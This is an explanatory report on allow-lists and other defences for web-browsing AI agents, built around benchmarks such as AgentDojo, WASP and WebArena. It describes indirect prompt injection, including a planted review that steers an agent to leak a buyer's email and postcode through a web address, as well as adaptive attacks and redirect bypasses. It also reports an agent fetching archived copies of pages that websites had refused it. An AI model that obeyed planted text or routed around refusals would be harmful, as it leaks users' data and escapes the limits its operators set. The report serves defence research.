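# Allow-lists and the usefulness of autonomous agents on the open web

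## What an allow-list does to an agent, and how the cost is measured

An allow-list is a list of what a computer system permits; the system refuses everything else. For AI agents, the list most often contains websites, but it can also contain tools, shops or e-mail addresses. An autonomous agent is a language model that repeatedly observes, chooses an action and carries it out with tools, with little human input. A browser agent does this on web pages, for example to book a hotel room or buy a kettle for someone.

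Companies put allow-lists on agents mostly for security. Anyone can write text on the web, and text can redirect a language model, so an agent that can visit fewer sites gives attackers fewer chances. The list also makes the agent less useful, because much of an agent's value comes from visiting sites its user has never heard of, which nobody approved in advance. Whether an allow-list is worthwhile depends on how many attacks it stops, how many legitimate tasks it blocks, and how often a person has to step in.

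### The agent loop and the poisoned review

Most web agents run the same loop, which *Mind the Web* (Shapira, Gandhi and colleagues, 2025) describes. Software collects the content of the current page and sends it to the language model with the user's task. The model returns an instruction, such as to click the "Continue" button. The software clicks it, the page changes, and the loop repeats until the task is done.

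Suppose a user asks for a well-reviewed kettle under $40, and the agent opens a product page with customer reviews. One review looks like a notice from the shop, with instructions to check stock in the buyer's area by opening a certain web address with the buyer's e-mail and postcode added to the end. A person would scroll past it, but the model may treat it as a step in the job. As soon as the browser requests that address, the attacker's server logs the details.

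This is indirect prompt injection: instructions planted in content an agent reads, meant to make it act for the attacker. Sending private data to someone who should not have it is exfiltration. The trick works because the model has no reliable way to rank text by its author. Simon Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, explains that the user's request and the stranger's review reach the model as one sequence of tokens, the word fragments that it processes. (Willison, a programmer, also coined the term "prompt injection".)

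Shapira and colleagues tested this kind of helpful-sounding planted text on four agents, including OpenAI's Operator. They tried nine kinds of attack, including leaking passwords, copying local files and switching on the camera, and report success rates of 80% to 100%. These results are for 2025 agents. To plant the text, an attacker only had to post a comment or buy an advertisement.

Browsers already address a related problem with the same-origin policy, which limits how code from one origin (the scheme, host and port of a web address) can interact with data from another. A script on the kettle shop's page therefore cannot read the webmail open in the next tab. An agent can still carry an attacker's instruction from the shop's page to the webmail, because it reads the shop's text and then types in the webmail tab, where the user is logged in. This does not break the policy, since no script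 crosses between origins.

### Deny by default

The idea behind allow-lists is older than the web. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) set out design principles for protecting stored data, including fail-safe defaults, which was to "base access decisions on permission rather than exclusion". This is now called deny by default, and it means the system blocks anything not expressly permitted.

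Their argument was about mistakes. If an administrator leaves an entry off a list of permissions, a legitimate user gets locked out and complains, and somebody fixes the list. An entry missing from a list of prohibitions lets an intruder in, and perhaps nobody notices. The argument is stronger on the web, where an attacker can register a new domain in minutes, so no list of bad sites will keep up.

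With agents, though, users may not complain about a refusal, because they may never learn of it. *Odysseys* (Jang, Koh and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 200 long web tasks, reports that when websites refused access to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, the model sometimes fetched old copies of the pages from the Wayback Machine, a public web archive, and carried on. Those refusals came from the websites rather than from an allow-list, but an agent could do the same under an allow-list that includes an archive, because the archive holds copies of a great many sites that nobody put on the list.

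### What a list can name

An allow-list can name whole sites or, more strictly, exact addresses. With exact addresses, the agent can open one particular page of a shop but not the same address with a postcode added to the end. A list can also name tools (the functions an agent can call), actions within a site, apps such as a calendar or a company drive, merchants the agent can pay, or recipients it can write to.

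The difference between reading and acting applies to all of these. Saltzer and Schroeder already treated reading and writing as separate permissions. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) similarly sorts 177,436 publicly available agent tools into those that read data, those that analyse it and those that change something outside the agent. The last group's share of use grew from 27% in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. General-purpose tools, such as those that let an agent operate a browser or a whole computer, drove the rise. These are awkward to put on an allow-list because a single entry, such as "browser", permits reading the news, posting under the user's name and transferring money out of a bank account.

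Reading on the web also involves sending information, because opening an address sends a request to whoever runs the server. The address itself can carry data, which is all the kettle review needed. The browser tests in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) account for this by counting going to an address as a consequential action, along with clicking and typing, but not scrolling or hovering.

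### The lethal trifecta

Willison's rule of thumb is now commonly used to judge when an agent is in danger. An attacker can steal data if an agent combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally, which Willison calls the lethal trifecta. Removing any one of the three prevents the theft. Different allow-lists restrict different parts of this combination.

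| The list names | What it limits | Part of the trifecta it weakens |
|---|---|---|
| Sites | Where the agent can browse | Untrusted content, and sending to unlisted sites |
| Exact addresses | Which complete links it can open | Sending, since a link with stolen data added no longer matches |
| Tools | Which functions it can call | Whichever part the missing tool supplied |
| Actions | What it can do on a page | Sending, if the list leaves out posting and submitting forms |
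| Apps | Which accounts and files it can open | Private data, and untrusted content where strangers can write into the app |
| Merchants | Where it can spend money | None directly; it limits who can receive a payment |
| Recipients | Whom it can write to or share files with | Sending |

"Weakens" is accurate in the first row because a shop on the list still carries reviews by strangers, which are untrusted content. OpenAI also objects to site lists because a trusted site can forward the browser to an untrusted one. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI Help*, argues that the route by which data leaves is by far the easiest of the three to restrict without making the system much less useful. Saltzer and Schroeder also had a name for that approach, confinement, which lets a borrowed program use data while making sure the program cannot release it.

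Blocking the ways an agent can send data out, however, only protects secrets. A planted review can still persuade the agent to buy a worse kettle without leaking any. The trifecta addresses only data theft, not the other damage an agent can do by spending money or publishing text.

Another defence leaves the sites open and splits the agent into two models. In this dual-model pattern, which Willison proposed in 2023, one model plans without seeing untrusted text, and the other reads that text but cannot act. In the kettle example, the planner uses only the user's request to set out the steps: open the page, get the price and the average rating, and order if the price is under $40. The reader goes through the reviews and stores its answer in a variable that the planner can pass along but not read. A planted instruction can still distort the rating, but it cannot make the agent open an address.

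The pattern works poorly when the next step depends on what the text contains. To "do the things on the list Maria e-mailed me", for example, the planner has to read the e-mail. Kolluri and colleagues handle such cases with information-flow control, which labels data by how trustworthy it is and who may read it, and checks those labels before each action.

### Measuring attacks, tasks and approvals

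The attack success rate is the share of attacks that reach the attacker's goal, and there are two ways to count it that can give wildly different numbers. Counting per attempt, testers score every try. Counting per scenario (one user task paired with one attacker goal), they score the scenario as lost if any of several tries succeeds. If a single try works with probability p, and tries are independent, then at least one of n tries works with probability

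1 − (1 − p)^n

A defence that lets through one attempt in a hundred fails in about 63% of scenarios if the attacker gets a hundred independent tries at each. Real tries are not independent. A fixed attack that has failed against an agent will probably fail again, which lowers the figure. An adaptive attacker, who refines the attack after seeing how the system responds, raises it again.

Definitions of "success" also vary. Kolluri and colleagues ran agents on WASP, a benchmark that plants instructions in simulated copies of Reddit and GitLab. They counted an attack as successful whenever it diverted the agent from the user's task, even if the attacker's goal wasn't achieved. This cautious definition yields higher success rates than counting only attacks that achieve their goal, such as getting the agent to send a password.

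An attack success rate for a site list means very little unless the reader knows where the testers put the attacks. A site list changes how often an attacker gets a try, but it does not change p on the pages it still admits. The list therefore looks worthless if testers plant the bad review on a listed shop, and perfect if they plant it on an unlisted one.

The other side of the exchange is the task completion rate, the share of legitimate tasks the agent finishes correctly. It takes two measurements, one with attacks present and one without, because the same defence can look expensive in the first and profitable in the second, or the reverse. In quiet conditions strict defences usually cost something: Kolluri and colleagues cite losses of up to 30% on AgentDojo, a benchmark of banking, travel, messaging and office tasks. Under attack the sign can flip. On the Reddit part of WASP, an undefended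 agent running OpenAI's o3-mini model finished 25.0% of its tasks, since the planted text often confused it. The same model with untrusted text hidden from the planner finished 58.3%. (WASP is kind to that design. The user's tasks are to upvote a post or comment on one, and the agent can do both without knowing what the post contains.)

Interruptions also matter. Approval load is the number of times the agent must ask a person for permission during a task. Kolluri and colleagues total it over a set of tasks but count only those the agent completed, reasonably assuming that a user would stop an agent that was getting nowhere. The total needs to be read alongside the completion rate, because an agent that fails every difficult task will appear to need few approvals.

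They combine the two in a measure called completion within k approvals:

completion within k = (tasks finished with at most k approvals) ÷ (all tasks)

At k = 0 the agent works alone. With no limit on k, the measure becomes the ordinary completion rate. On AgentDojo, an o3-mini agent that had to ask before every consequential action finished 24.3% of tasks at k = 0. The same model finished 59.1% when it asked only about actions that broke an information-flow policy and could plan around that policy. Kolluri and colleagues also point out that earlier work unfairly compared defended agents that got no approvals with undefended agents that in effect had unlimited approvals. A good part of the apparent drop in completion rate under the defence came from that mismatch.

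What the person approves matters as much as how often. If a harmless e-mail contains ten errands, an agent can ask about each errand or ask once whether the e-mail is trustworthy. Approving a website is like approving the whole e-mail. The person is interrupted much less, but the approval covers everything on the site, including anything strangers post there later.

All of this assumes that the person is paying attention, but people who face frequent prompts start to approve them unread. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) says that the value of human approval varies with workload, interface design, familiarity and time. If approvals are a formality, it says, the agent is in practice more autonomous than its settings suggest. It proposes checking how long approvals take and how often reviewers reject or edit something, and inserting deliberately wrong proposals, blocked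 before they can do harm, to see who catches them.

### The coverage arithmetic

Suppose an allow-list contains each site a task needs with probability c. A task that needs k sites (k now counts sites, not approvals) can be completed only if all of them are on the list. If the sites are independent, the probability of that is c^k.

| Chance that a needed site is on the list (c) | 1 site | 3 sites | 5 sites | 8 sites |
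|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.51 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.43 |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.77 | 0.66 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.92 |

An allow-list that covers 90% of the sites agents need permits 90% of one-site tasks but only 59% of five-site tasks. To permit 90% of five-site tasks, the list would have to cover about 98% of the sites they need.

The independence assumption is weak because sites that people use together tend to be on a list together. An administrator who approves one airline probably approves several, and one who has never heard of a hobby will miss all of its forums. This clustering raises the share of tasks that get through, to at most c. If the gaps are instead spread out so that each one blocks a different task, the share falls to 1 − k(1 − c). So for five sites at 0.9, the true share is between 0.5 and 0.9 whatever the pattern of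 gaps, and the independence estimate of 0.59 is nearer the low end.

Substitution changes the result far more. If any of m interchangeable sites will do for each step, a step fails only when the list lacks all m of them, and the task succeeds with probability (1 − (1 − c)^m)^k. With two candidates per step, the five-site figure rises from 0.59 to 0.95. Weather forecasts and plane tickets are available from many sites, but a user's own bank has no substitute, and neither does much local information. One example task in *AssistantBench* (Yoran, Amouyal and colleagues, 2024) starts with a map search for nearby gyms, then goes to each gym's own website for the class schedule. The agent learns which gym sites it needs only after the map search, so a list written beforehand would include them only by luck.

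An agent can also ask its user to approve an unlisted site instead of being blocked. If it can ask about one such site per task, and the user agrees, the share of five-site tasks that aren't blocked at c = 0.9 rises from 59% to 92%. If it can ask about every unlisted site, it asks an average of 0.5 questions per task. However, each question is about an unfamiliar site, where the user has the least information to base a decision on.

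c^k is an upper bound on the agent's success rate, because the agent can still fail a task when the list allows every site it needs. When Jang and colleagues tested Opus 4.6 in spring 2026, it fully completed 97.8% of their easy tasks, which span fewer than three domains, and 11.0% of the hard ones, which take more steps and more sites. A list would mostly have blocked tasks that the agent was going to fail anyway. As newer models finish more of the long tasks, the same list will block more tasks that the agent could have completed.

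### How many sites a task needs

Benchmarks give very different values for k, largely because their designers set it when they choose the tasks and rules. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *An Illusion of Progress?*, built 300 tasks over 136 websites, gave the agent a starting address for each task and told it not to use Google Search. That amounts to one site per task. By contrast, the answers to the 214 tasks of Yoran and colleagues are spread over 525 pages on 258 websites, which is more sites than tasks.

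Newer collections report the number of sites per task directly. *CAP* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) has 420 tasks that need three websites on average, with a range from 2 to 14. For *Mind2Web 2* (2025), a benchmark of laborious research questions, people did 30 of the tasks by hand and visited eight websites per task on average, with a range from 3 to 31. At c = 0.9, an allow-list lets through 73% of three-site tasks, 43% of eight-site tasks and about 4% of 31-site tasks.

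These counts don't come from a sample of ordinary use. Xu and colleagues deliberately wrote cross-site tasks, and Jang and colleagues threw out any task composed from browsing histories that spanned fewer than two sites. People doing research by hand also visit useless sites, so a count of visits overstates what the task needed. But the counts also mostly omit sites that hold a user's private data, because Xu and colleagues dropped 31 of their 139 candidate websites for requiring a login or blocking automated visitors, and Jang and colleagues filtered for login requirements as well.

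The best evidence for c comes from real use. In *The Adoption and Usage of AI Agents*, Yang, Yonack and colleagues (2025) classified the requests that 100,000 people made to the agent in Comet, the browser of the AI search company Perplexity, between July and October 2025. Five sites or groups of sites received 43% of requests, and sixteen received 64%. The data tie each request to one site, so they don't help estimate k. A short list can therefore cover many requests, but its coverage depends heavily on the kind of task. The five most popular sites for each kind of task covered 97% of requests about videos and 28% of those about managing accounts.

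An average over such different errands is misleading. If those two shares are used as values of c, and the agent is given equal numbers of three-site video and account tasks, the list lets through 91% of the video tasks and 2% of the account tasks, or 47% overall. Averaging the coverage first and then cubing it would give 24%. Users who mostly want video tasks done would hardly notice the list, while those who mostly want account tasks done would find the agent useless.

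The sites at the top of Comet's ranking are Google's document editors, e-mail services, LinkedIn, YouTube and Amazon. Any allow-list meant to preserve as much ordinary use as possible will start with these, and all of them carry text that strangers can write.

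## AgentDojo and its successors: fixing the permitted actions in advance

An allow-list of sites cannot keep planted instructions away from an agent, so some researchers limit what the agent can do during a task, and set those limits before it reads anything an attacker could have written. The result is still an allow-list, but it lists tools or steps instead of sites. A language model writes it from the user's request, and it lasts for one task.

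### The tool filter

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark with four simulated settings: an office suite, the messaging app Slack, a travel agency and a bank. It has 97 user tasks, such as paying a bill saved as a text file, and 27 attacker goals, such as e-mailing a security code to a stranger. Pairing every task with every attacker goal in the same setting gives 629 test cases. Ordinary code scores them by inspecting the mailbox or the bank account afterwards, because a language model judge might also be misled by the planted text.

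The main attack is a message written to look like it comes from the user. It addresses the model by name and contains an instruction to do the attacker's task before the user's. Against an undefended agent running OpenAI's GPT-4o, the attack succeeded in 47.7% of cases by one published count and 57.7% by another. Its success rate was highest, at 92%, in the Slack setting, where the agent also reads web pages and attackers control much of the text it sees.

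The tool filter is a simple defence. Before the task starts, the model gets the user's request and the names of all the tools and picks the ones it will need, and the software removes the rest. An agent asked to summarise some e-mails keeps the tool for reading mail but loses the tool for sending it, so it can't carry out a planted order to forward the mailbox.

The filter cut attack success to 7.5%, while task completion under attack rose slightly, from 50.0% to 56.3%. Debenedetti and colleagues report that attacks lowered completion by 15 to 20 points with every defence they tried. Without attacks, the filter's completion rate would therefore be between about 71% and 76%, compared with 69.0% with no defence, so the filter does not seem to have reduced completion on these tasks. But these are 2024 results for a 2024 model, and the attack used a fixed text that was not designed to get around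 the filter.

The filter did little to reduce the agent's usefulness because many of the tasks only read data, while most of the attacks had to send or change something. The filter can't block an attack that needs the same tools as the task, which was the case in 17% of the test cases. For example, an agent that needs to send an e-mail for its task can also send one for an attacker. If all the attacks that got past the filter were in that 17%, the success rate there was about 44%, not much below the rate with no filter.

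The filter also depends on the model being able to tell from the request which tools it will need. If the request is to follow the instructions in a colleague's e-mail, the model has to guess. It can keep every tool, which removes the filter's protection, or leave out one it needs and be unable to finish the task. Debenedetti and colleagues also describe a slower attack on agents that handle several requests in one conversation, in which the planted text tells the agent to wait until a later task makes the tool needed for the attack available.

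### CaMeL: fixing the steps as well

Permission to use an e-mail tool normally covers every recipient and every message. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that an injected prompt can then leak data in a plausible-looking e-mail. CaMeL (2025), again with Debenedetti as first author, grants permission for each individual call instead of for the whole tool. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which extends CaMeL, describes how CaMeL works. For a request such as "e-mail Maria the total from my latest invoice", the stages would be as follows.

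1. A planning model reads only the request and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python: find the invoice, extract the total, send it to Maria.
2. An interpreter runs the program and calls the tools itself.
3. A second model, which has no tools, reads the invoice and returns the total.
4. The interpreter stores the total with a tag that records where it came from and who may read it.
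5. Before each tool call, a policy looks at the tool, its arguments and their tags, and allows or denies the call.

The split between the two models, called the dual-model pattern, stops the invoice from adding steps to the program. The invoice can still corrupt a value that a legitimate step uses, and the tags address this subtler problem. If the program looked up Maria's address and found one in a document that a stranger wrote, the tag would show where the address came from, and the policy could block sending anything there.

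Wizwand's *Agent Task Completion and Safety on AgentDojo Slack stock (test)*, a leaderboard page, lists no successful attacks against CaMeL in the Slack setting. It gives a completion rate of 68.6% with OpenAI's o4-mini at high effort and 48.6% with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. A leaderboard entry is weaker evidence than the original experiment, and this one has no undefended agent to compare with. Still, the 20-point gap between the two models under the same defence suggests that much of the loss in completed tasks comes from the difficulty of writing a correct program without seeing the data. The entry also doesn't show how many approvals users would have to give. Kolluri and colleagues note that CaMeL's evaluation counted only tasks completed with no approvals.

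They also identify the main restriction, which is that CaMeL's plan cannot depend on what the tools return.

### FIDES: tightening permissions as the agent reads

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) relaxes that restriction. Its agent, FIDES, chooses each step as it goes, but loses permissions once it has read something untrustworthy.

FIDES uses information-flow control, labelling each piece of data by whether it is trusted and who may read it. Anything derived from two documents is untrusted if either document is, and only people who could read both may read it. Under two basic rules, the agent may take a consequential action only if trusted data led to the decision, and it may send information only to people entitled to read it. Costa and colleagues combine these rules differently for different tools, so that an agent can, for instance,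 post a harmless message after reading untrusted text.

When a tool returns untrusted text, FIDES puts it in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. The planner can pass the variable to another tool unread, or have an isolated model extract something from it into a new variable. It can also read the variable, but from then on its decisions count as untrusted and most consequential tools stop working.

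There is a narrower way to look inside. Suppose the user wants the agent to check three e-mails for a meeting request and, if it finds one, add the meeting to the calendar. The isolated model can answer the first part with a bare yes or no. An attacker may be able to flip that answer, but a single bit has no room for an instruction. (Costa and colleagues left this device out of the version they tested, since most AgentDojo tasks didn't need it.)

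They tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. The first three rows below give completion rates without attacks, and the last gives the share of tasks whose steps depend on data the agent has not yet read.

| | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no rules | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary agent with the rules | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES with the rules | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |
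| Tasks that depend on unread data | 5.0% | 10.0% | 43.8% | 42.9% |

Averaged over the four settings, the ordinary agent completed 84% of tasks without the rules and 42% with them. FIDES completed 50%. That is still a large drop from 84%, although a better model reduces it. With OpenAI's o1, FIDES went from 41% to 68% on the travel tasks, and its average lead over the ordinary agent under the rules grew from 8 points to 16.

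The ordinary agent let through 152 attacks, the tool filter 20, and FIDES with its rules on none. The filter reduced successful attacks by about 87%, which roughly matches the 2024 result, though the attack was worded differently. With its rules off, FIDES let through 21, so hiding the text stopped most of the attacks and the rules stopped the rest. The ordinary agent with the rules also let none through, so FIDES improves on the rules alone by completing more tasks.

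The last row of the table explains many of the failures. Costa and colleagues call a task data-independent if a single sequence of tool calls and a single final response would solve it whatever the data contained. About 20 of the 97 tasks are data-dependent, mostly in banking and Slack. Several banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it. FIDES blocks these on purpose, because prompt injections also work by getting an agent to follow instructions in the data it reads.

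The result of zero successful attacks depends on correct labels. Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if any attack in AgentDojo is placed there, so no attack could arrive in a field marked as trusted. In a real deployment on the web, somebody has to work out which fields strangers can write to, and a single field wrongly marked as trusted gives an attacker a way in.

### PRUDENTIA: planning around the rules

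The planner in FIDES isn't given the rules that govern it, so it may open a variable it doesn't need to read and then be unable to finish the job without asking someone. PRUDENTIA, which Kolluri and colleagues built on top of FIDES, shows the planner what each tool requires and whether the planner's decisions currently count as trusted. Before opening a variable, the planner must state why it needs to and list the actions it plans to take afterwards.

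PRUDENTIA can then ask the user to vouch for the untrusted text once if consequential actions will follow, or read it without asking if none will. In one run, the user wanted a summary of the day's appointments and a password-reset link from an e-mail. PRUDENTIA worked out that it only had to report back to the user, so it read the text and finished without any approvals.

Kolluri and colleagues compared the agents on AgentDojo with several models. The GPT-5 results are the most favourable to PRUDENTIA. The ordinary agent in this table asks before every consequential action, while the other two ask only when an action would break a rule.

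| Agent, running GPT-5 | Completed with no approvals | Completed with unlimited approvals | Total approvals on completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 35.1% | 72.3% | 52.0 |
| FIDES | 57.1% | 78.9% | 41.3 |
| PRUDENTIA | 72.7% | 80.0% | 7.3 |

PRUDENTIA needed about one approval for every eleven tasks it completed. With GPT-4o, though, FIDES did better than PRUDENTIA. FIDES finished 50.3% of tasks alone and needed 7.8 approvals, while PRUDENTIA finished 42.5% alone and needed 23.8. Planning around a set of rules requires a model that reasons well. It also uses more text, so with GPT-4o a task cost 4 to 6 cents under PRUDENTIA and 1.5 to 3.3 cents under FIDES.

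These runs contained no attacks. Kolluri and colleagues say attack success is zero by design, assuming that the labels are right and that a person would reject any harmful action they were asked to approve. The second assumption is much more plausible with 7 approvals than with 52.

There is not much left to gain on this benchmark without human help. If about 77 of the 97 tasks are data-independent, an ideal planner that never asked anyone would complete roughly 79%, and PRUDENTIA with GPT-5 is already at 72.7%. (The ceiling is approximate, because an agent can sometimes read untrusted text and finish without any consequential action.)

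### WASP: the same idea in a browser

AgentDojo's agents call well-defined tools, whereas a browser agent has to click and type on pages where the site's own buttons sit next to strangers' comments. WASP tests browser agents on simulated copies of Reddit and GitLab, a site for software projects. It has 21 attacker goals, 12 on GitLab and 9 on Reddit. Each goal is paired with two harmless user tasks and two forms of attack, for 84 cases in all. The attacker either writes the instruction in a post or uses the post to tell the agent to click a link whose address contains the instruction.

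To run PRUDENTIA here, Kolluri and colleagues labelled each site's own buttons and boxes as trusted and anything users had posted as untrusted. Consequential actions, such as clicking, required a trusted decision. Across four OpenAI models, attackers diverted the ordinary agent in 15% to 29% of GitLab cases and 36% to 61% of Reddit cases, but never diverted PRUDENTIA. It also needed no approvals, while the ordinary agent would have needed one to four per task.

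PRUDENTIA completed 73% to 85% of tasks on GitLab and 50% to 64% on Reddit, and in every configuration it completed at least as many as the ordinary agent. The tasks make this unusually good tradeoff possible, since the agent can upvote a post or comment on it without reading it.

### Baya: compiling a web task into a program

*Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (Chow, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) applies CaMeL's approach to a wider range of web tasks. Its agent, Baya, writes a complete Python program before it interacts with the live site. This requires a description of what the site can do, so the researchers prepared a catalogue of each site's operations, listing the inputs each operation needs and the errors it can return. The catalogue is in effect an allow-list of actions within a site.

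The researchers built these catalogues by hand. GitLab already offered 1,028 documented operations for software to use, but the Reddit-like forum offered only 16, enough for only a third of the tasks, and lacked basics such as voting and replying. They filled the gaps with small scripts that operate the browser.

Given a request, a coding model searches the catalogue, writes a program and tests it against simulated responses. A separate process then runs the program on the real site. If it fails, the model can revise it up to three times, but it receives only error messages that the trusted code generates. This is because an error message that quoted a product review would let the reviewer send text to the model.

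Chow and colleagues tested Baya on 581 tasks from a corrected version of WebArena, a benchmark of self-hosted copies of websites. They compared it with reactive agents, which look at the page after every action before choosing the next action. Across three models, Baya completed 77.8% of tasks. A reactive agent that could use both the browser and the catalogue completed 66.7%, and one with only the browser completed 55.1%.

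The results behind this average vary widely by site and model. On the forum's 106 tasks, Baya beat both reactive agents by about 40 points or more with every model. On the other 475 tasks, it beat the reactive agent with the catalogue by 387 tasks to 302 when both ran Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. With Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash it was two tasks behind, and with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna it lost by 335 to 363. Baya did less well on these tasks partly because some jobs are easier to do on the page. Reordering an item there takes one click on "Reorder", while Baya's program has to find the customer and the old order, build a new cart, fill in the addresses and submit it. Baya was also slower, at 327 seconds per task against 87, and cost about twice as much.

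On WASP, attackers never diverted Baya, while they diverted the browser-only agent in 25.5% of cases and the agent with the catalogue in 16.2%. But only one configuration of the reactive agents ever carried out the attacker's whole goal, in 5.6% of its forum cases. With Sonnet 4.6, the reactive agent with the catalogue resisted every attack without any special defence and completed 91.7% of the forum tasks, compared with Baya's 61.1%. For that model, Baya's guarantee lowered completion by 30 points without measurably improving security against these particular attacks. The comparison involves no approvals, because Baya's program either runs to the end or fails.

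The guarantee stops a page from adding actions to the program, but Chow and colleagues exclude attacks that only change the outcome, such as a seller's text that gets the agent to buy a counterfeit.

### When the next step depends on an unfamiliar page

In all these experiments, the agents worked in prepared settings. The gym task from AssistantBench is a better test of how they would do on the open web, because the agent learns which websites it needs only after searching a map.

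The tool filter would keep the browser, since the task needs it, and so would give almost no protection. A CaMeL program could loop over whatever gyms the map returned, but its author would have to specify how to find a timetable on pages it had never seen. Baya would need a catalogue for every gym's website. PRUDENTIA could open an unfamiliar page and read it, but under the rules used for WASP, each later click would need an approval, or the user would have to vouch for the page, which means trusting a site they have probably never visited.

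Chow and colleagues concede much of this. They recommend reactive agents for sites that change often, tasks that need exploration, and jobs that span many websites. These cover a large part of what people would want an agent to do on the open web.

The benchmarks contain few tasks in which the agent has to take new instructions from what it reads. Chow and colleagues cite an analysis of WebArena that found none. According to that analysis, an ordinary program could complete 81% of WebArena's tasks on its own and would need a language model only to interpret text in the other 19%. AgentDojo's figure of about a fifth isn't directly comparable, because Costa and colleagues use a broader definition of data-dependent tasks that includes the meeting-request task, which a program could handle with an "if" written in advance. Neither benchmark samples ordinary use, so they can't be used to estimate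 how many real requests a fixed plan would fail.

Open-ended requests are also easier to attack. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) built an adaptive attacker, a language model that repeatedly rewrites the planted text and is told only whether each version worked. They sorted user requests into three groups: those that specified the action and all its details, those that specified the action but left the details to a document, and those that left even the action to a document. Attacks succeeded far more often on the third group.

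PIGuard, one of the defences tested, tries to recognise planted text and remove it. It blocked every fixed attack on an agent running GPT-4o-mini, but the adaptive attacker got through 28.0% of the time. A version of the abstract on Wizwand gives 64% for requests that leave the action open. Five defences had kept the success rate of fixed attacks near zero on GPT-4o-mini, and of these only Progent, which restricts the agent's tool calls, withstood the adaptive attacks. This is good evidence that restricting actions works better than trying to spot planted text. However, Ma and colleagues point out that defences that restrict actions need a clear specification of what the agent is supposed to do, and they argue that users typically leave the details to the agent.

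Another option is to leave the plan open and check each action when the agent proposes it. *AIRGuard* (Qin, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) does this on the principle that content may inform the agent but only the user or a trusted policy can authorise an action. For example, a document that calls a web address an "audit" service doesn't thereby authorise the agent to send a report there. AIRGuard is a form of graded trust, which gives more or less authority according to source, action or risk. Depending on the risk, it can allow an action, run it in isolation, block it or ask the user.

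With Sonnet 4.6, AIRGuard cut attack success from 36.3% to 5.5% on AgentTrap, a benchmark of malicious add-ons and helper files. On a second benchmark, an agent running Anthropic's smaller Haiku 4.5 completed 76.0% of harmless tasks with AIRGuard, compared with 52.0% and 42.0% under two rival defences. Unlike Baya's agent, an agent using AIRGuard can change its plan after reading something new, but some attacks still succeed. Both benchmarks consist mainly of work with files, code and business tools, so they give only indirect evidence about agents browsing unfamiliar websites.

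## ChatGPT: checking exact addresses, and a mode that closes the exits

People ask ChatGPT about anything, and the agent often can't tell which page it needs next until it has read the current one, so OpenAI can't set the steps in advance. In early 2026 the company described two measures that let the agent choose its own steps but restrict how data can get out. One checks each web address before the agent opens it. The other, Lockdown Mode, switches off most features that connect ChatGPT to the outside world.

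### Two objections to lists of trusted sites

OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) says that letting the agent open links only to well-known sites helps but isn't enough.

Many legitimate sites redirect visitors elsewhere, so a link can start on a trusted site and forward the browser to an attacker's. Software that checks only the first address will miss this. The security company Tenable (2025) found this flaw in an earlier version of ChatGPT's link check, which trusted links on Microsoft's search engine, Bing, even though they could forward the browser to other sites.

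A site list can deal with redirects by checking every address along the way. *Silent Egress* (2026) tested a small model running locally and found that site lists and redirect checks worked considerably better than defences written into the model's prompt. So redirects aren't much of a reason to give up site lists.

OpenAI's other objection, false alarms, is harder to answer. People use far more than the most popular sites, so a strict list produces frequent warnings, which train people to click through them. If a list covers 90% of the sites a user needs, and an agent does five tasks a day with eight sites each, about four of its 40 daily visits will trigger a warning. If one warning in a thousand concerns a real attack, the user will see a real one roughly every eight months. OpenAI gives no figures for this effect, though Anthropic has measured how often users of its own agents approve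 such requests.

### How the address check works

The problem is older than web agents. *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, a post on the security blog Embrace The Red, reports that its author told OpenAI in early 2023 that ChatGPT could leak data without a click from the user. OpenAI added a first check that December. The blogger kept finding ways around it, and found that the macOS and iOS apps lacked it. OpenAI strengthened the check around August 2025, and in January 2026 published an explanation and a technical paper, *Preventing URL-Based Data Exfiltration in Language-Model Agents*.

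The check tests whether the complete address was already public, independently of any user's conversation. If it was, the address is much less likely to contain a user's private data.

1. OpenAI's crawler, a program that scans public pages much as a search engine does, records the addresses it finds. It has no access to conversations or accounts.
2. A planted review tells the agent to check stock at `stock.example/check`, with the buyer's postcode added. The agent falls for it and puts together `stock.example/check?postcode=90210`.
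3. Before sending any request, the software looks for that complete address in the crawler's records. It may find `stock.example/check`, but this doesn't count as a match.
4. The software therefore either tells the agent to try another site or warns the user that the link is unverified and may include information from the conversation.

If the address matches, the agent opens it without asking. This is still an allow-list, but a crawler compiles it, so it can include pages that no administrator has heard of, such as a gym's timetable. According to Embrace The Red, ChatGPT also treats an address the user typed as safe for the rest of the conversation.

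OpenAI calls the check Safe Url. According to the company's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), the check also covers page visits and bookmarks in its browser, Atlas, and searches and page visits in Deep Research, which compiles long reports from many sources. Anthropic has a similar rule for its Claude chatbot. Claude's tool for reading web pages accepts only exact addresses that the user entered or that Claude's search tool returned (Willison, 2026). A researcher, Ayush Paul, found a gap in that rule too, which Anthropic has closed.

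### What the check leaves open

OpenAI guarantees only that the check prevents the agent from "quietly leaking user-specific data through the URL itself". Data can still leak this way if the user sees the warning and approves it. The check also doesn't ensure that a page is truthful or remove planted instructions from it, and an agent could still post the postcode in a public comment.

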